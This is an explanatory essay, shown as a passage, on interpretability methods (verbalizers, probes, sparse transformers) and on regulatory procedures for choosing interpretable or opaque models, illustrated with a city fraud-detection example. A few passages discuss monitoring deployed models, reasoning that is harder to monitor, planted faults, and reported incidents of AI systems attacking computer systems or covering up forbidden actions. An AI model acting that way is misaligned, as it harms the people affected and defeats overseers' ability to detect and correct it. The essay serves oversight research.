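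This result is expected if the method works. However, the verbalizer is also a language model, and it might infer from traces of the conversation that the conversation looks like a test, even if the model under study doesn't use that fact. Ruling this out requires interventions like the one with the rabbit. In a separate experiment, AI agents investigated a model in which researchers had planted a hidden fault. Agents with access to the descriptions found the fault's root cause more effectively than those using other methods. This is evidence that the tool is useful for investigations, even when individual sentences in the descriptions are false.

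### From full explanations to monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while turning a network's activity into text is proving practical. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

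One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers monitor those steps for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what information inside the model led to the action.

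Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for turning a model's activity into text. A monitor can be less accurate than an explanation, because it can be useful even if it gets the details wrong. But as with chatbot filters, harmful cases are so rare that if the tools often invented suspicions, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

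A probe is a simpler monitor that outputs a score instead of text. It is a weighted sum of a model's activations, and researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic's newer chatbot filters use probes because the model has already calculated the activations, so the probes add very little computation. A score gives an investigator much less information than a paragraph would, but it can't contain invented details.

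The Jacobian lens falls between a probe and a full description. It uses one fixed calculation per layer to turn the model's activity into a list of words for the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that filters out noisy data when deriving that calculation. They report, as an early result, that this version was more reliable in their tests at revealing the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning.

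### Reading the model itself

Some researchers think the copies may be unnecessary. The case for them rests largely on superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and so mixes unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for this. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, seemed readable. But Cammarata found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret in networks that had the same size and training data but used ordinary later improvements to the design.

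Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the evidence on language models is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with the model's own neurons, ignoring weak activity, and the transcoders did substantially better on every measure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. A researcher who studies neurons directly can still misinterpret them, but doesn't have to check whether a second network has copied them correctly.

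Another possibility is to train the model to be easier to read. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* takes a modest step in this direction. Two attempts to improve the verbalizer's training failed. One rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the text supported, but the score rose because the measure began to count different sentences, not because more claims were supported. Training the original model together with simple readouts worked, making certain facts easy to recover from the model's activity.

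A more thorough approach makes the whole network sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed for a simple task and studied what was left.

One task was to close a quotation in Python code, where quoted text can begin with a single or double quotation mark. The remaining circuit is small enough to describe.

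1. Two neurons in an early layer register that a quotation mark has appeared and which kind it is.
2. Attention in a later layer skips over the text in between, finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end.
3. The model outputs the matching mark.

The circuit could do the task on its own, and the model failed at the task when the researchers removed the circuit's few connections. The circuit consists of the model's actual weights, so it has no error terms or frozen attention. On average, the circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

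Sparse training is the language-model version of Rudin's advice to use a readable model from the start, but Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They also found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while leading language models have many billions. Sparser weights made the models easier to read but less capable, although larger models gave a better balance between the two.

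Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned links that translate between their activity at each layer. Researchers could then make a change in the sparse model and carry it over to the ordinary one. The early results were promising, but the sparse model is again a surrogate, so the model people use could contain a mechanism that the sparse one lacks.

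## Published procedures for choosing

Researchers who study language models usually start with an opaque model that already exists. An organisation that hasn't yet picked a model has more options, and regulators, researchers and companies have published procedures to help it choose.

To compare the procedures, suppose a city wants to rank benefit claims so that investigators check the most suspicious first. It tests two models on 10,000 past claims that investigators checked in full, 100 of which were fraudulent. Each model flags the 500 claims it ranks highest. The city stops payments on flagged claims during the investigation, which takes weeks.

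| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds found | 82 | 79 |
| Frauds missed | 18 | 21 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 418 | 421 |

The gap between the models may be luck. If two equally good models disagreed about only three of the frauds, the same model would catch all three a quarter of the time. If they disagreed about more, a gap of three would be even weaker evidence that one model is better. Whichever model the city uses, about 84% of the people who lose their payments will be honest.

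### The British steps

The most detailed procedure is in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, which does research on data science and AI. *Task 3* of the guidance sets out the steps for choosing a model.

1. Find out what the field expects and how the system could affect people. Lenders must be able to justify their decisions, which largely dictates a transparent model, while medicine puts more weight on extensive testing.
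2. Measure how well the current system performs and how easy it is to explain. This gives a baseline for judging a more complex replacement.
3. Look at the data. If they describe people's behaviour or social circumstances, give priority to an interpretable model and avoid opaque ones. A complex model may suit biological or physical data in scientific research or in tasks such as vehicle navigation.
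4. Use interpretable methods where possible.
5. Use an opaque model only after considering its risks, confirming that the organisation can manage it, and finding explanation tools that can give people meaningful reasons for a decision. Keep a record of why the team chose it.

The city would probably conclude at step 3 that it should avoid the opaque model, because benefit claims describe people's income, households and past behaviour. Step 4 leads to the same conclusion, because a good interpretable model exists.

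The city could still train the opaque model as a "challenger", to compare with the main model or to find useful features. The insurance method maidrr used an opaque model in this way. If the city found from the challenger that a pattern of address changes marked the three extra frauds, it could add that pattern to the interpretable model and record what it means. But if investigators saw the challenger's results while making decisions, the ICO would hold it to the same standard of explanation as the main model.

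The steps closely follow *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a Turing Institute guide for the public sector. Its four guidelines for teams are to look first at context and impact, use standard interpretable techniques when possible, take special care with opaque systems, and consider people's capacity for understanding. Leslie accepts that a lack of explanation may not matter in some uses, but finds it deeply problematic where the data could carry traces of discrimination. The ICO's third step turns that concern into a rule about types of data.

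The ICO recommends giving heavy weight to safety and performance in high-impact uses of biomedical data, but this rule doesn't fit every case neatly. The pneumonia records were biomedical, but the dangerous asthma pattern in them came from how hospitals had treated people, and ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed it. The steps also set no limit on how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. The city's choice is easy when the models find 79 and 82 frauds, but the ICO doesn't say what to do if the interpretable model finds only 50.

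Organisations that reach step 5 can consult the ICO's *Annexe 3*, which lists explanation tools such as surrogates, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, and gives the limits of each. In its checklist, the ICO asks teams to tell staff and the people affected that such tools don't give a full picture. The annexe recommends R² as a good measure of how well a surrogate matches the original model, but a high R² can hide a large error for the one claimant who wants an explanation.

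The guidance is not binding in itself. According to ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2*, it sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. It has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. In March 2026 the ICO published separate draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation. The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) reports that new regulations, due to take effect on 12 May 2026, require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The firm expected the code later that year.

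### Two proposed rules against needless opacity

Rudin proposes two laws favouring interpretable models. The first would ban deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling an opaque model in that situation could count as a form of false advertising. The second, weaker law would let organisations introduce opaque models but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

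The first rule would settle the city's case only if someone decided whether 79 counts as equal to 82. Read literally, the rule permits the opaque model, because 82 is higher than 79. If "equal" means that the models can't be told apart in a fair test, the rule forbids the opaque one. The second rule avoids this problem by letting the city use either model as long as it publishes both figures. Residents could then ask whether catching three more frauds was worth using a system nobody can follow.

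Both rules depend on a serious search for an interpretable model. A company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to look hard for an interpretable one. A weak learning method can also make interpretable models seem worse than they are, as C4.5 did on the heart disease data. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to encourage companies to use interpretable methods carefully. That would work better if outsiders could obtain the data and try to beat the reported figure, which is difficult with confidential benefit records.

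She makes two practical arguments for the rules that apply to the city. The first concerns facts outside the database. Suppose the model flags a claimant because of a large bank deposit, and an investigator knows that the money came from a collection for a funeral. If the model adds points for each fact, the investigator can subtract the points for the deposit, but with an opaque model the investigator has no obvious way to tell how much the score should fall.

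The second argument is about typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries per person. If staff get 1% of entries wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would contain at least one error, compared with about 5% for a model with five inputs. A readable model with 130 inputs would receive just as many wrong entries, so this is an argument for using fewer inputs. Still, a readable model would make it easier for a claimant to see which wrong entries mattered.

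Rudin also considers the effect on companies, which earn money from models that competitors can't copy. Governments or charities could instead pay a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. She concedes that too broad a ban could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

### Controls before explanations

*Beyond Explainability*, published in 2018 by the software company Immuta and the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, sets out a procedure that relies mainly on added controls. Burt, Shirrell and colleagues start from the view that more accurate models are often harder to explain. They accept opaque models if the team consciously decides to give up some explanation and writes that decision down.

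1. Record what the model is for, which outcomes it must avoid, and which alternatives the team considered.
2. Give responsibility to three groups. The first builds and tests the model. The second, made up of other data scientists and lawyers, checks their work. The third audits the system at least every six months.
3. Compare incoming data with the training data, watch the outputs, and send alerts to people who can act on them.
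4. Plan how to withdraw the model and what would replace it. The auditors need enough authority to do this.

The city could use its opaque model under this procedure, but it would need to review the model often, because Burt and colleagues call for more intensive reviews of models that could do more harm.

The first step might do more for claimants than the choice of model. Honest people losing their income for weeks clearly belongs on the list of outcomes to avoid. If the city kept paying until an investigator found evidence of fraud, no one would lose their income because of a false flag, but the 79 or 82 people who were committing fraud would be paid for a few more weeks.

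The procedure also includes a warning about feedback loops, in which a model affects the data later used to retrain it. Once the system is running, investigators will find fraud mainly among the claims it flags. A model retrained on their findings will learn little about the kinds of fraud the system missed. The city can limit this by also checking a random sample of claims.

The procedure's main weakness is that it has no rule for rejecting a model. A city could record a poor reason for choosing the opaque model, appoint all three groups and still comply. Burt and colleagues borrowed much of the structure from the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks, which regulators have since replaced.

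### What financial supervisors ask of banks and insurers

Banks have long had to manage "model risk", the chance of losing money because a model is wrong or misused. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines how the rules for managing this risk work for opaque models. It points out that complexity raises a model's risk rating and a higher rating brings stricter requirements, so the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

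They suggest that supervisors could first make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, by testing both on a variety of substantially different inputs. Supervisors could then grant a waiver to a model that falls slightly short of the standard for explanations, but only if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The bank would have to add safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions.

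The city's opaque model would not qualify for such a waiver, because a lead of three frauds in 100 is neither unambiguous nor large. A model that found 95 frauds might qualify. Its circuit breaker could, for instance, stop all new suspensions if the share of flagged claims suddenly doubled.

International guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, offers more options. Insurers could use only simple models, or use complex models only to test and refine traditional ones. Where the risks are high or the explanation tools are poor, they could consider a simpler model.

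American regulators have moved towards fewer fixed demands. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April, replaced the 2011 guidance. A bank first assesses how complex a model is, what it is for and how much business depends on it. The bank then tests the model as rigorously as that assessment warrants, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and has independent experts challenge it. To check the design, the bank may examine the theory behind the model, but for some models it may be more practical to measure interpretability or compare the model with others. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law, and lenders must still give refused applicants the reasons.

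The new *Guideline E-23* from OSFI, Canada's banking and insurance regulator, also doesn't ban opaque models or any other particular modelling approach, according to Mondaq. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies in proportion to a firm's size and risk. OSFI added guidance on explanations for every stage of a model's life after firms asked for more detail.

Supervisors disagree more sharply about models that a bank buys. In a British survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because other companies had supplied it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates treats a bought model as unfit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to test such a model using the best information available. A city that bought its fraud model from a secretive vendor would fail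 under the Emirati approach but might pass under the Japanese one.

Many of these documents rely on human oversight to make up for missing explanations, but some officials doubt that this is enough. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, consider overall accountability more important. The experiments in which clinicians often followed a biased model support this doubt. In the city example, an investigator who reviews one claim at a time may not notice that 84% of flags are wrong. A manager who is accountable for the total number of wrongful suspensions has a reason to find out, and can raise the threshold or switch the system off.

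### Where the verdicts differ

Under all the procedures, the city should consider what its model is for or how much harm it could do, and under most it should also compare the model with a simpler one. The procedures differ on what should happen after that. The table applies the banking procedures to the city by analogy.

| Procedure | Can the city use the opaque model? | Assumption behind the answer |
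|---|---|---|
| UK guidance | Only as a challenger | People can find bias more easily in a readable model |
| Ban where an equal rival exists | Not if 79 counts as equal to 82 | Readable models usually perform as well |
| Duty to report rivals' accuracy | Yes, if it publishes both figures | Publicity discourages poor choices |
| Controls first | Yes, with reviews and an exit plan | Reviewers can catch errors without following the model |
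| Waiver for better performance | No, because the gain is too small | Only a large gain makes up for a missing explanation |
| US bank guidance | Yes, after testing | Tests and later outcomes reveal serious errors |

Much of the disagreement is about whether people make fewer mistakes when they can read the model. In this case, a small improvement would be enough. The readable model wrongly flags 421 people, three more than the opaque one. If investigators could clear nobody with the opaque model, but following the readable model's calculation let them clear four of the 421 (less than 1%) before their payments stopped, fewer honest claimants would suffer under the readable model.

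A readable model does not guarantee even this small gain, because investigators in a hurry may accept a clear but mistaken score. The city could measure the effect by giving two groups of investigators the same flagged claims. One group would see the readable model's points, and the other would see only the opaque model's score. The city would then count how many honest claimants each group clears and how many frauds it lets through.

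The accuracy assumption is easier to check, because the city has already trained both models. The evidence here favours Rudin, but other cities might find a larger gap in accuracy on their own data. It is therefore safer for a procedure to require the comparison than to assume either result.

Nobody seems to have tested whether organisations that follow any of these procedures get better outcomes. The Federal Reserve cites fifteen years of supervisory experience and feedback from banks, not a comparison of banks that did and didn't follow the old guidance. The ICO cites research on what firms do, such as their growing use of challenger models, not on whether customers benefit. A national benefits agency could test this by randomly assigning procedures to local offices and counting frauds found, honest people suspended and decisions reversed on appeal.

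### When there is no readable rival

Most of the procedures become much less helpful if the city also wants to use the letters and documents that claimants send in but only a large language model can read them well enough.

Rudin's ban would not apply, because no interpretable model performs as well, and the ban sets no other conditions on using an opaque one. She accepts that some high-stakes task might require a completely opaque model but had not encountered such a task in her own work. The ICO advises against opaque models for social data, which the letters contain, but it also recognises that interpretable methods may not be feasible for complex inputs such as images and speech. The city could proceed only if explanation tools gave claimants meaningful reasons, and such tools are least dependable for the largest models.

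Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that a language model's own account of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. They think the lack of explanation may limit firms to low-risk uses, which would rule out using the models to stop someone's benefits. The US guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about them.

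Added controls are still an option in this situation. The insurance guidance recommends human oversight and other guardrails where a good enough explanation is impossible. It also recommends systems that fail safely or pass unfamiliar cases to a person. Burt and colleagues suggest splitting a decision between several models, so that only some parts are hard to explain. For example, the city's language model could extract dates and amounts from a letter, and the interpretable model could use them to rank the claim. Investigators could then check each extracted fact against the letter, but they would still miss anything the language model had left out.

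### Choosing how closely to look inside

An organisation that adopts a neural network must also decide how much effort to spend studying it. Barez and colleagues arrange the methods by the kind of evidence they provide. Behavioural tests establish what a model does. Attribution methods, such as SHAP, and probes can indicate which inputs or internal activity carry relevant information. Mechanistic analysis, such as circuit tracing with interventions, is needed to establish how the model produces a result.

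Barez and colleagues match methods to particular jobs. They reserve mechanistic analysis for questions that less demanding methods can't answer, because it takes the most computing power and research time. These questions include whether a model hides its intentions, whether it lacks a dangerous ability, and whether a safety guarantee will hold beyond the tested inputs.

| Job | What matters most | Promising methods |
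|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model in use | Scale, robustness | Probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery |
| Auditing a model during evaluation | Finding as many real faults as possible | Behavioural tests, probes, automated audits by language models |
| Steering a model away from harmful behaviour | Precision, low cost | Prompts, or adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity |
| Checking whether written reasoning is genuine | Fine detail | Tests with altered inputs, circuit discovery, interventions on activity |

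The city would mostly need behavioural tests. To find out whether its language model treats claimants with poor English as more suspicious, it could submit pairs of letters that state the same facts in fluent and broken English and compare the results.

The recommendations are weakest for proving that something is absent. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural tests can't do this, but they warn that current mechanistic methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. They therefore want auditors to state how much they examined. For example, an auditor who examined only the most influential tenth of connections could report finding no deception circuit there, but couldn't claim that none exists in the model.

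It is also unclear how often the more expensive methods improve an audit. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which tools that answer questions about a model's activity gave auditing agents no clear advantage over behavioural tests. But in Anthropic's experiment with a planted fault, the agents that had such a tool did better. An auditor can try both kinds of method on a model with a known fault before paying for the more expensive one.
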